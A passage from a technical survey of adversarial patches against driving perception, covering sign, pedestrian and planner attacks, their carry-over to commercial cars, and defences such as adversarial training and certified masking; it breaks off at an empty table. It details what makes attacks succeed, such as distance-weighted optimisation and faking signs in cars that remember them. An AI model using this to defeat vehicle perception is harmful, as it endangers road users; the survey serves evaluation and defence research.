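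One experiment with patches in street scenes replaced the printer and camera with CARLA, a driving simulator, and used a simple perspective transformation to compute the gradient. Across 20 scenes, a detector's AP50 was 43.3% with an ordinary painting on the board. A patch optimised by digital pasting lowered AP50 only to 38.7% when the simulator rendered it. When the optimisation used the simulator's own images, AP50 fell to zero, largely because the detector confidently reported so many objects that weren't there. A version limited to pixel changes of 8 out of 255 still lowered AP50 to 4.2%.

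These figures suggest that a rendering mismatch alone can hide most of an attack's strength, and that a weak result from a digitally optimised patch does not prove a model safe. But the "physical world" in this test is a simulator, so closing the gap between a pasted image and the simulator does not remove the differences between the simulator and a real street.

### Optimising in rebuilt streets

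Simulators have their own errors, and lighting is again a common one. *ACTIVE* (2023) reports that reflections in a realistic renderer mostly hid two earlier adversarial car textures, which had been made with simpler renderers that lacked reflections. Wong and colleagues found that CARLA's daylight bleached their patches, so they replaced the realistic lighting with slight colour variations. This made the attack easier to optimise but left out an effect the patches would face on a real street.

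Newer work starts from recordings of real places. A common tool is 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small translucent blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the recorded ones. The renderer is differentiable, so gradients can pass from the detector's output back to a texture in the scene. Yuan and Zhang use reconstructed scenes to evaluate patches, but an attacker can also use them to optimise patches.

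*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for patterns that cover a whole car. Its reconstruction separates the surface colour from the light falling on it, so the method can relight the car during optimisation, while an image translation model relights the background to match. It also searches for the views and lighting in which the attack is weakest and optimises the attack for those, whereas EOT optimises for the average. Average precision was 6.56% lower than with the best competing attack in digital tests and 6.12% lower in physical ones. The similar margins are encouraging, but they reflect the combined effect of the better scenes and the worst-case search.

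MotionPatch, by Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), gives a clearer account of what each part adds. It optimises a clothing pattern that hides pedestrians from a detector, so it is not a sign attack, but it faces the same problem of one print and many frames. The researchers rebuilt 70 scenes from Waymo's driving recordings for training and 18 others for testing. They inserted animated pedestrians, hid them behind nearer objects where the depth data required it, and adjusted the lighting on their clothes to suit the scene. A further loss term penalises patterns whose effect comes and goes between neighbouring frames. Removing one part at a time gave these success rates:

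| Version | Success in rebuilt scenes |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.0% |
| Without the frame-to-frame term | 74.5% |
| Without the lighting model | 71.2% |
| Without the rebuilt scene | 62.1% |
| Without pedestrian motion | 59.8% |

The rebuilt scene accounts for 23 points here and the lighting model for 14, but the tests also ran in rebuilt scenes, which favours a pattern optimised on images from the same renderer. The table measures how well the training matches the test, and only indirectly how well either matches a real street.

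When a real pedestrian wore MotionPatch, the detector found the wearer in 7.5% of frames by day and 25.4% in the dark, compared with 55.7% in the dark for the next best attack. This is strong evidence that the complete method works outside the simulator. It doesn't show how much the reconstruction contributed, because the physical tests compared MotionPatch with other attacks and not with versions of MotionPatch that had parts removed.

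Some of the digital comparisons with other attacks also need checking. The same success rates against two further detectors, 68.96% and 79.94%, appear both for attacks with full access to those detectors and for a pattern made against a different detector. The competing attacks' figures differ between the two settings, as expected.

### From a simulator to a real car

None of these studies drove a car past two signs, one made with adaptation and one without, which would be needed to measure what adaptation adds on the road. The closest evidence on how far simulated attacks carry over to a physical car comes from *Mind the Gap!* (2021), in which Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a one-sixteenth-scale car with a simulated copy on a matching track. They trained three steering models separately for each setting and attacked them by adding a precomputed alteration to the camera frames, either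 throughout a lap or only near a curve. Each model drove 12 attacked laps per setting.

| Steering model | Failed laps, simulator | Failed laps, real car |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The attack was more harmful in the simulator than on the real car for two of the three models, and by a wide margin for Chauffeur. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images are noisier and more varied, which makes their pixel values harder to exploit. By contrast, ordinary disturbances such as blur and poor light tended to cause more severe failures on the real car than in the simulator. The attack was never printed, so the gap between its simulated and real effects excludes the losses that D2P was designed to reduce.

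The study used image translation to measure the real car's position in the lane, because the car had no sensor for it. Stocco and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to make simulator images look real, then trained a second network on the translated images to estimate the position. On real photographs, the second network's average error was 2.3 cm on a track 52 cm wide. The CycleGAN had evidently preserved the position of the road in the image, which is coarse structure. An adversarial pattern may depend on much finer detail, and the experiment did not test whether translation preserves it.

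## Do the attacks hold up in complete driving systems and independent tests?

A driving system rarely acts on one model's output for one frame. Several other steps usually come between the camera and the brakes, and most of them make a brief error less likely to affect the car's movement.

### Why a wrong output need not become a wrong manoeuvre

A tracker links detections of the same object across frames. It usually drops an object only after the detector has missed it in $R$ consecutive frames. If the detector misses an attacked sign with probability $q$ in each frame, independently of the others, the chance that it misses the next $R$ frames is $q^R$. With $q=0.9$, that is 59% for $R=5$ and 1.5% for $R=40$. Both values of $R$ come from existing trackers.

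The timing of the error matters too. A car at speed $v$ that can brake at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d_{\min} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 35 mph and 6 m/s², this is about 20 metres. An attack that hides a stop sign only at closer range comes too late, because the car is already braking. An attack that works only at long range also fails if the detector finds the sign before the car reaches the 20-metre point.

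A map can give the car a second source of information about permanent signs, but not temporary ones. Lidar or radar can confirm that a pedestrian is there but cannot normally read a speed limit. The planning and control software may also override a bad output, as Wong and colleagues found in simulation.

A steering model that has drifted briefly to one side may also steer back once the view changes. But *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites patches on the road surface that made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could react.

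### Stop signs in a simulated driving system

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks could make a car run a stop sign. They chose Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack, RP2, and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. They printed full-size signs, put them beside a real road and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. For each stretch of road, they measured how often the detector found the sign.

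They then fed these detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo software and standard speed and steering controllers. The simulated car approached the stop sign ten times at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks made the detectors miss the sign in up to 71.2% of cases, averaged over distance, but the car never ran it. With SIB, for example, the detector YOLOv3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake.

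The 71.2% also overstates the attack on the detector itself. It belongs to RP2 and the detector YOLOv2, which has a short range even for ordinary signs:

| Distance | Unaltered sign detected | RP2 sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0–0.1% |

The overall figure is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges, including five in which the detector never found the unaltered sign. By the same calculation, the unaltered sign has a "success rate" of 66.4%, so RP2 added only about five percentage points.

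When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks for an approaching car, the violation rate rose from zero to an average of about 70%, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the detector and speed. The earlier absence of violations therefore does not mean that the rest of the system makes a car safe.

One of their two changes was to sample the sign's size in the image according to how often each size occurs as the car approaches. Earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s=fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is close to size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$, so the sign is small in most frames. The other change was to optimise only for distances at which a detection can still affect whether the car stops. Either change alone raised the violation rate by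 only 20 to 28 percentage points on average. The redesigned attacks still needed full access to the detector.

The result of zero violations also depended on hard braking. In a further test of FTE at 35 mph with different trackers and braking rates, the original attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average. All the violations occurred when the car braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². At the gentler rate, the car needs about 36 metres to stop, so it has to recognise the sign much earlier.

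Pedestrians were less well protected than stop signs. A published T-shirt pattern led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs before any redesign and 82% after. For this test, however, the researchers digitally added the patterns to recorded video.

The simulation may also underestimate the attacks' effect, because it dropped detections at random according to the measured rates. Real misses probably come in runs, since neighbouring frames look alike, and a tracker is much more likely to lose a sign during one long run of misses than during the same number of scattered ones. Attackers can deliberately try to cause such runs, as in MotionPatch.

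### Tests on commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), members of the same research group, tested RP2, SIB and FTE again, this time on four recent, unnamed car models sold in the United States. They had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised the patterns on two public detectors and relied on them to work on the cars too. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

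Each of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign type was tested three times. The attack succeeded every time in two combinations and never in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer to other models.

| Car and sign | Remembers signs? | Attack combinations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
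| Car 2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The second column refers to a design that Wang and colleagues discovered during the tests. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. A tracker typically keeps an object for less than three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

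Such a memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose the approach consists of $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch $j$ with probability $f_j$. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed in every stretch. To fake one, it has to succeed only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

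With five stretches and a 50% chance in each, hiding works 3% of the time and faking works 97% of the time.

Applying these formulas to measurements on public detectors lowered RP2's success rate at hiding a stop sign from 56.8% to 6.6%, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. SIB's success rate at hiding a sign fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, but its success rate at faking one reached 87.6%. When SIB had to transfer to other models, it hid a sign 12.4% of the time and faked one 64.2% of the time. The commercial tests covered only hiding attacks, so they excluded faking attacks, which memory helps.

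The formulas assume that the stretches are independent. If an attack succeeded throughout half of all approaches and failed throughout the other half, hiding and faking would both work 50% of the time. The real figures probably lie between 50% and the formulas' results.

Memory doesn't explain the pattern in the table either. The only car without it resisted all six attacks, and the only car the attacks fooled had it. Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate, but poor transfer to unfamiliar models is at least as plausible.

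The test conditions also made it hard to hide the sign. The cars drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres away, so each approach took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph it would take under four, giving the car far fewer chances to detect the sign. Each combination also had only three runs, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

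Earlier results had seemed more alarming. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that adversarial signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving conditions. FTE's developers had also fooled a commercial car, yet their attack failed on all four cars here. Success on one car is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on others. Poor results in earlier tests are also weak evidence that an attack will fail, because one of the two successful combinations used RP2, which had transferred less than 20% of the time in its original tests. Some commercial systems may be easier to fool than the academic models researchers usually attack.

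### One patch under many viewing conditions

An attack has to work from wherever the camera is before it can get past a tracker or a memory. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to measure this outside controlled conditions. They printed 60 patches designed to make detectors report objects that weren't there, such as a person or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 phone pictures of the patches in public places, with no fixed distance, angle or lighting.

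The patches worked much less often in the photographs than as digital inserts when tested against the detector used to make them. The table gives the share of images in which the detector reported the chosen object, or any object, at the patch.

| Detector | Chosen object, digital | Chosen object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
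| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Printing and photography account for only part of the drop, because the photographed patches were also smaller. They usually covered about 2% of the image, whereas the digital ones covered 5–25%. Among patches covering less than 10%, those for Faster R-CNN produced the chosen object in 7% of digital images and 15% of photographs. Size therefore explains much of the difference for chosen objects, but a clear drop remains for the "any object" measure.

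That looser measure also counts errors that the adversarial pattern may not have caused. Detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, and Braunegg and colleagues did not test a plain coloured card for comparison.

AdvScene's virtual camera can move freely around a reconstructed scene, so it can cover more positions than volunteers can photograph. To validate the method, Yuan and Zhang compared each of their photographs of printed patches with a rendering from the same position. The attack succeeded in 45.26% of the photographs and 45.96% of the renderings. The simpler method of pasting in a warped picture of the patch gave a success rate of 51.72%.

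The averages match closely partly because errors cancel out. Within three metres, the renderings stayed within about five points of the photographs. Beyond three metres, they overstated success by 15 to 17 points, while simple pasting understated it by 11 to 12. Yuan and Zhang therefore rely mainly on their results at short and medium distances. Drivers and cars have to read signs from much further away, where the validation is weakest.

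However, a single success rate doesn't show how much the attack depends on the camera's position. In driving scenes reconstructed from Waymo's recordings, moving the camera to one side of the original viewpoint could weaken the attack much more than moving it to the other. A car always passes a roadside sign on the same side, so many positions around the sign are irrelevant and a few matter a great deal. The detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR also failed in different places under the same camera movements. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at steep angles and some distances.

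Yuan and Zhang tested detectors and classifiers without a tracker or a planner. They also optimised each patch from a single viewpoint, so patches made for a whole drive-by might work over a wider range.

### Current planners and vision-language models

Newer driving models turn camera images directly into a path, so an attack doesn't have to get past a separate sign detector or tracker. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi and colleagues attacked four of these models on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. They made one patch for each model and pasted it onto nearby vehicles in the images, covering half of each vehicle's outline. The table gives the share of scenes in which the chosen path led to a collision for which the self-driving car was at fault.

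| Planner | No patch | Random pattern | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The patch made collisions about ten times as common for DiffusionDrive but hardly affected GTRS-DP. However, when the attack could slightly alter the whole front-camera image, GTRS-DP's collision rate rose from 11.3% to 50.7%, the highest of the four. Resistance to a patch is therefore weak evidence of resistance to other attacks.

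Random patterns succeeded in 42–55% of cases and adversarial patches in 51–69% by the researchers' own measure of attack success, but the difference between them is much clearer in the collision rates. Collision rates also depend on the choice of scenes. GTRS-Dense collided in 7.9% of unaltered scenes in the whole-image test and 0.7% in the patch test, a difference larger than the effect of the patch.

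NAVSIM calculates these collisions by comparing the planned path with recorded traffic that doesn't react. The planners also had no final safety check on the path they chose. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding one.

Fernandez and colleagues found far higher failure rates when they tested vision-language driving models in simulation. Besides the highway billboard, they tested a patch on a bus shelter beside a crossing with a pedestrian on it. With the patch in place, three models made the unsafe recommendation to keep going in 68–73% of frames. One of them, Dolphins, mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of frames without the patch and 21.2% with it. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames with the patch, but its recommendations were almost as unsafe as those of Dolphins.

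The errors lasted for six to eight frames in a row on average, with frames half a second apart. Requiring several frames to agree, which helps against scattered errors, would not have stopped them. But the highway figures are hard to reconcile with the range at which the attacks worked. Fernandez and colleagues state that the attacks failed beyond 30 metres and within 5, and a car at 85 km/h covers those 25 metres in about one second, enough for only two or three frames.

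They also report no test with an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern in the same place, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the optimised pattern. The models ran in a driving simulator, but the study counts recommendations, not crashes.

### What carries over to GAN-made signs

The attacks in these tests all optimised the pattern directly instead of using a GAN. Only PhysGAN's own developers have tested its sign on the road, and a person was steering.

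Trackers, braking distances and the driving system's memory of earlier detections would be obstacles for a GAN-made patch on a stop sign, as they are for any printed pattern. The success rates measured for other patches do not carry over to GAN-made ones. Requiring a patch to look natural usually weakens it, so a GAN-made patch would probably do no better than the patches already tested, but nobody has tested one under the same conditions.

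The stop-sign results are even weaker evidence about PhysGAN, which attacks the steering angle directly. A steering model may have no tracker or stored sign to correct its errors, so the planner tests are a closer comparison. Their results range from almost no effect to a tenfold increase in collisions.

A realistic attack, such as a sign that resembles an ordinary advertisement, could be harder to filter out, but none of these tests measured this. Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector to find adversarial patches in their photographs, and it reached an AP50 of 94.3%. A detector trained on patches of random noise reached 93.6%, so detection mostly required recognising a colourful shape that didn't belong in the scene.

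### How much do rare successes matter?

There is strong evidence that tests on single models overstate the threat from attacks that hide stop signs. Published attacks that fooled detectors in a large share of frames caused no violations in the main simulation and failed in 28 of 30 combinations on commercial cars. A 50% or 70% success rate against a detector is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that a car will run a stop sign.

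But 6.67% is also a misleading estimate of the danger, because the successes were not spread evenly. Two patterns worked in every run on one car's stop-sign function. A printed sign stays in place, so on a road with 10,000 cars a day, if one car in twenty had the vulnerable system, 500 would pass the sign daily and all 500 might fail in the same way. These failures would be less scattered than ordinary detection errors, so a safety case that treats failures as independent would miss this risk.

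The consequences of an attack depend on what the car does with the sign. In the commercial tests, an attack succeeded when a symbol was missing from the car's display, and the driver could still see the road. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether any car failed to brake. A self-driving car has no driver to notice the error, and a car that brakes for a fake sign could cause a crash even with an attentive driver. Wang and colleagues told all four manufacturers about their results, but without access to the software they could not determine why one car was so much easier to fool than the others.

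## Does adversarial training protect against physical attacks?

Trackers and stored signs can limit the damage when a model is fooled, but they don't make the model harder to fool. Adversarial training changes the model itself. Its protection against printed patterns depends largely on whether the attacks used in training resemble later ones.

Standard adversarial training lets the attack change every pixel slightly, whereas a sticker changes a few pixels by a lot. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, adapt the objective by adding a mask:

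$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\odot M\|_\infty \le \beta} L\big(\theta,\; x+\delta\odot M,\; y\big)\Big].$$

The mask $M$ is a grid of zeros and ones the size of the image, and $\odot$ multiplies it by the alteration $\delta$ pixel by pixel, so only pixels where $M$ is one can change. The limit $\beta$ is large, which allows bold colours. The inner maximisation still searches for the worst pattern, but training now also requires choosing where the patch goes. Designing a full patch for every position in every image at every training step would take far too long. The main methods differ mostly in how they avoid this.

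### Training sign classifiers on simulated stickers

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) introduces defense against occlusion attacks (DOA), which searches for an attack in two steps. It first slides a plain grey rectangle over the image to find the position that raises the loss most. It then fixes the rectangle there and searches for the worst pattern inside it, using many small gradient steps. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist ten positions and tries only those.

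They tested DOA on 40 images of stop signs, with a digital version of the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues designed. For comparison, they tested standard adversarial training and randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and picks the most common classification. The attack used 1,000 steps and had full access to each model.

| Training | Accuracy, all unaltered signs | Accuracy, stop signs with stickers |
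|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 25.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| DOA, faster version | 95.8% | 84.0% |
| DOA, full search | 92.5% | 90.5% |

Standard adversarial training worked against the attack it was designed for. When every pixel could change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the model trained that way classified 64% of signs correctly, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. The adversarially trained model's weakness against stickers therefore seems to come from training on a different kind of attack. DOA still helped against stickers despite some mismatch, since it trained on a single square and the stickers were several small rectangles.

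With the full search, the error rate on unaltered signs rose from 1.3% to 7.5%, a serious drawback on ordinary roads, where a car passes far more unaltered signs than altered ones. Protection also weakened as patches grew beyond the size used in training, about 5% of the image. Against the kind of patch Brown and colleagues designed, the faster version got 90.7% of signs right when the patch covered 5% of the image and 58.7% when it covered 25%. The ordinary model got 75.9% and 22.5% right.

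In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) optimize the patch's position along with its pattern. After each change to the pattern, their method tests a two-pixel shift of the patch and keeps it if it raises the loss. One version tests all four directions, and a version that needs less computation tests a single random direction. Half of the images in each training batch are unaltered.

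Their results on German traffic signs show how much the patch's position matters. The table gives the share of signs each model got wrong, with patches covering 6.25% of the image. An attacked sign counts as wrong if any of 33 attempts succeeded.

| Patches used in training | No patch | Patch in one fixed place | Patch that can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 12.5% | 98.8% |
| Random colours, random places | 2.0% | 6.7% | 79.9% |
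| Adversarial, one fixed place | 2.1% | 3.0% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial, random places | 2.1% | 3.4% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial, moved in one random direction | 2.4% | 3.1% | 10.4% |
| Adversarial, moved in the best of four directions | 2.7% | 3.3% | 10.6% |

A model trained on patches in one place resisted patches there but almost none elsewhere. Training on patches of random colours also gave little protection, so the training patches need to be adversarial and appear in varied positions. Most of the benefit came from placing the patches at random, and optimising their position added about six points.

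Unlike DOA, this training did not reduce accuracy on unaltered signs. One likely reason is that Rao and colleagues kept patches off the central 10×10 pixels of the 32×32 image, after finding that patches there hid essential features. DOA's rectangle could go anywhere, including over the number on a speed-limit sign. This restriction makes Rao and colleagues' result less reassuring, because a real attacker can put a sticker in the middle of a sign, as PS-GAN's placement method allows.

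The measured protection also depends on how strong the attack is. On a dataset of small everyday photographs, the best model's error rate was 24.4% under an attack with 50 steps and three restarts, but 45.1% under the full set of attacks, which used up to 1,000 steps.

### One patch for many images

The patches in both of these methods are specific to one image, whereas a printed sign has to work in every frame. From the defender's side, the inner maximisation for such a universal patch $\xi$ is

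$$\max_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,r}\; L\big(\theta,\; F(x,\xi,r),\; y\big),$$

where $F$ pastes the patch into image $x$ at a random position $r$. The best patch depends on the whole dataset and on the model's current weights, so in principle the search has to start again after every update to the weights. Reusing a fixed collection of patches avoids the cost, but the model can learn to ignore those particular patches and stay vulnerable to new ones.

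Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, keep a library of patches and update it along with the model. Each training step takes a stored patch $\Xi$, improves it with a few gradient steps to get $\xi$, and trains the model on $\xi$. The stored patch then moves part of the way towards the improved one:

$$\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi + \sigma\,\xi .$$

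With $\sigma = 0.25$, the patch moves a quarter of the way. The next search from that patch starts close to a good answer because the model has changed only slightly since the last one. Each patch has its own incorrect target class and step size to keep the library varied.

In a test on small photographs of 200 kinds of object, with patches covering 14% of the image, this method (MAT) kept 53% accuracy under the strongest of four attacks, compared with 2% for the ordinary model. An earlier defence that updates a single shared patch kept 41% when the attack started from random noise but only 9% when it started from a piece of a real photograph, so testing only the random-noise attack would have made that defence look effective.

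Metzen and colleagues also trained a traffic-light detector. The attack patch covered 0.45% of the street image and was meant to work without touching a traffic light. It cut the ordinary detector's mean average precision from 0.41 to 0.09. With MAT, the detector scored 0.35 under attack, or 0.38 when the library started from pieces of real photographs, and its precision on clean images stayed at 0.41. Li and colleagues seem to have overlooked this experiment, since they describe earlier patch-based training as limited to classification.

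The patches were all digital. Much of the damage they did to the ordinary detector was to make it report traffic lights that weren't there. The share of real lights it found fell only from 47% to 37%. MAT largely prevented both false detections and missed lights, though it found slightly fewer real lights than the ordinary detector in clean images (45% versus 47%).

### PBCAT: patches plus faint noise

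Object detectors add a difficulty, since one image may contain many objects and each could carry a patch. PBCAT, the method of Li and colleagues, builds its training attack in four steps:

1. It gives each object a 50% chance of carrying a square patch, at a random position near the middle of the object's box. If the position were fixed, the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch.
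2. It divides the square into 64 smaller squares and measures the loss gradient in each.
3. It keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes affect the loss most, and applies the bold pattern only there.
4. It adds noise to the whole image, changing no pixel by more than 4 out of 255.

PBCAT adds faint noise during training because some attacks cover far more of an object than a patch does. A printed clothing texture, for example, can cover most of a person. Training on patches that large hides so much of the object that the detector learns badly, while faint noise can cover the whole object without hiding it. PBCAT computes the gradients for the attack and the model update in the same pass, so it needs about as much computation as standard adversarial training.

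The main test measured how well Faster R-CNN, a common detector, found people under three attacks. AdvPatch puts a patch on people in photographs. AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover the clothing of a computer-rendered person, and AdvCaT uses a camouflage pattern. The attacks were adaptive, with full access to each defence. The table gives AP50 for the undefended detector, for five of the ten defences tested that use filtering, masking or similar methods, and for two forms of adversarial training. One of these, AdvOD, trains only on faint noise over the whole image.

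| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT | Clean photographs | Clean renderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 96.2 | 86.4 |
| LGS | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 95.9 | 86.4 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 96.1 | 81.1 |
| FNC | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 96.8 | 81.9 |
| SAC | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 92.3 | 88.1 |
| AdvOD | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 | 95.9 | 92.5 |
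| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 | 95.4 | 92.5 |

PBCAT gave the best protection against all three attacks and lowered the score on clean photographs by less than a point. AdvOD, which never trained on a patch, achieved about half of PBCAT's gain against AdvTexture. Both methods start from a network already adversarially trained on ordinary photographs, so PBCAT's gain over the undefended detector does not come from its new steps alone.

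The paper gives PBCAT's score against AdvTexture as 60.2 in the main table but 63.3 in two later ones. It also calls SAC the best of the other defences against AdvPatch, although Jedi scores seven points higher in its table. PBCAT still leads the other defences despite these inconsistencies.

The benefit varies between detectors. On FCOS, PBCAT raised AP50 under AdvPatch only from 53.9 to 58.0, and AdvOD lowered it to 29.9. On DN-DETR, PBCAT raised AP50 under AdvPatch from 2.4 to 56.3, but AP50 under AdvTexture reached only 16.8. In a test on 80 kinds of everyday object, with a separate small patch designed for each, adversarial training raised Faster R-CNN's average AP50 from 18.4 to 37.8, which still leaves the detector far from reliable.

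To test physical attacks, Li and colleagues ran the detector, with and without adversarial training, on four videos supplied by the developers of the two clothing attacks. The undefended detector often missed the people wearing the clothes, while the trained one found them in most frames. Li and colleagues give no counts, and the clothes were presumably not designed to fool the trained detector.

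Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches and found that the attacks were stronger in dim light. Poor conditions can affect the detector as well as the pattern, and a digital test in normal light would miss this effect. This challenges the argument that digital tests are sufficient because printing and photography usually weaken an attack.

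### Filtering and masking

Most competing defences leave the detector's weights unchanged and try to remove the patch. LGS smooths areas where pixel values change abruptly. SAC and NAPGuard use a second network to find the patch, and Jedi detects areas with unusually dense detail. FNC limits unusually strong responses inside the detector. These methods are attractive because a developer can add most of them to an existing system without retraining it.

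These defences do well against attackers who don't know about them. Zheng and colleagues tested nine of them on 11 detectors, using patches designed to fool the detectors but not the defences. Without a defence, the detectors averaged an AP50 of 30.7 for people, and the three best defences each raised that to about 76. One of the three, PAD, took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

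Much of this protection can disappear when the attacker designs the patch with the defence in mind. On Faster R-CNN, LGS averaged 80.6 in Zheng and colleagues' tests but scored 24.1 under Li and colleagues' adaptive attack, worse than no defence. NAPGuard fell from 85.8 to 47.0, while Jedi fell only from 68.1 to 64.4. The two studies used different patches and images, so these drops are approximate. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, although defences that use complex or random models resist them better.

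Li and colleagues compared adversarial training with ten other defences, none of which scored above 6.0 against either clothing attack. Most of those defences were designed to find a small patch, so the comparison makes adversarial training look somewhat better than it is.

Natural-looking patches, such as those from a GAN, are a particular problem for filters. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the patches' overall statistics and those the filters learned. Researchers had commonly assumed that the cause was the patches' lack of fine detail. Retraining existing defences on a more varied collection of patches raised AP50 by 15 points on average.

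Masking can also guarantee that a patch won't change the final label. PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with square masks and compares the classifier's answers. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests a version for traffic signs with 36 masks, placed so that at least one completely covers any patch of up to 2.4% of the image. If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks (666 combinations), the final label stays correct whatever a patch within that size limit looks like. The mask that covers the patch restores the right answer, and adding a second mask does not change it. PatchCleanser rejects a wrong answer under any other mask because that answer changes when a second mask covers the patch.

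The guarantee held for only 4.8% of signs with an ordinary classifier, because a mask over the centre can hide the symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. Saxena and colleagues trained the classifier on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, which raised the figure to 60.0%. Accuracy on clean signs, with the masking in place, fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

This is not adversarial training, because it does not search for a worst case. Random patches barely helped in Rao and colleagues' tests, where the adversarial pattern was still present in the classifier's input. Here the mask removes the pattern, so the classifier only has to recognise a sign with parts missing.

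In tests with digital patches, the masked system classified 85.7% of signs correctly, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary, unmasked classifier. The patches targeted the classifier without its masks, so an attack designed to get around the masks might lower accuracy further. The masked system's accuracy against the worst allowed patches must lie between the guaranteed 60.0% and the measured 85.7%. The guarantee doesn't hold if the patch is larger than the masks allow for, and checking one image can take hundreds of passes through the classifier.

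### Depth estimation on the road

Some driving systems use a model that estimates the distance to each object from a single camera image. A patch on the back of a car can make the car seem farther away, or leave a hole in the depth map where the car should be. These models are often trained without measured distances, so adversarial training has no correct distances to compare the output with.

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, train a depth model using two neighbouring views of the same street. They paste a flat picture of a car into both views in correct perspective, at a distance of 5 to 10 metres and an angle of up to 30 degrees. The attack alters up to a tenth of the car's pixels in the first view to make the car seem as far away as possible, using expectation over transformation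 (EOT) to cover different positions and backgrounds. The model then estimates depth from the altered view. Correct depths show where each pixel should appear in the second view, so the program can use that view to rebuild the clean first view. Wrong depths distort the rebuilt picture, and training reduces that distortion.

Monodepth2 is a model that estimates depth. The table shows how many metres an attack shifted its estimates for the car, on average, at distances from 5 to 30 metres.

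| Attack on the car's image | Original model | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
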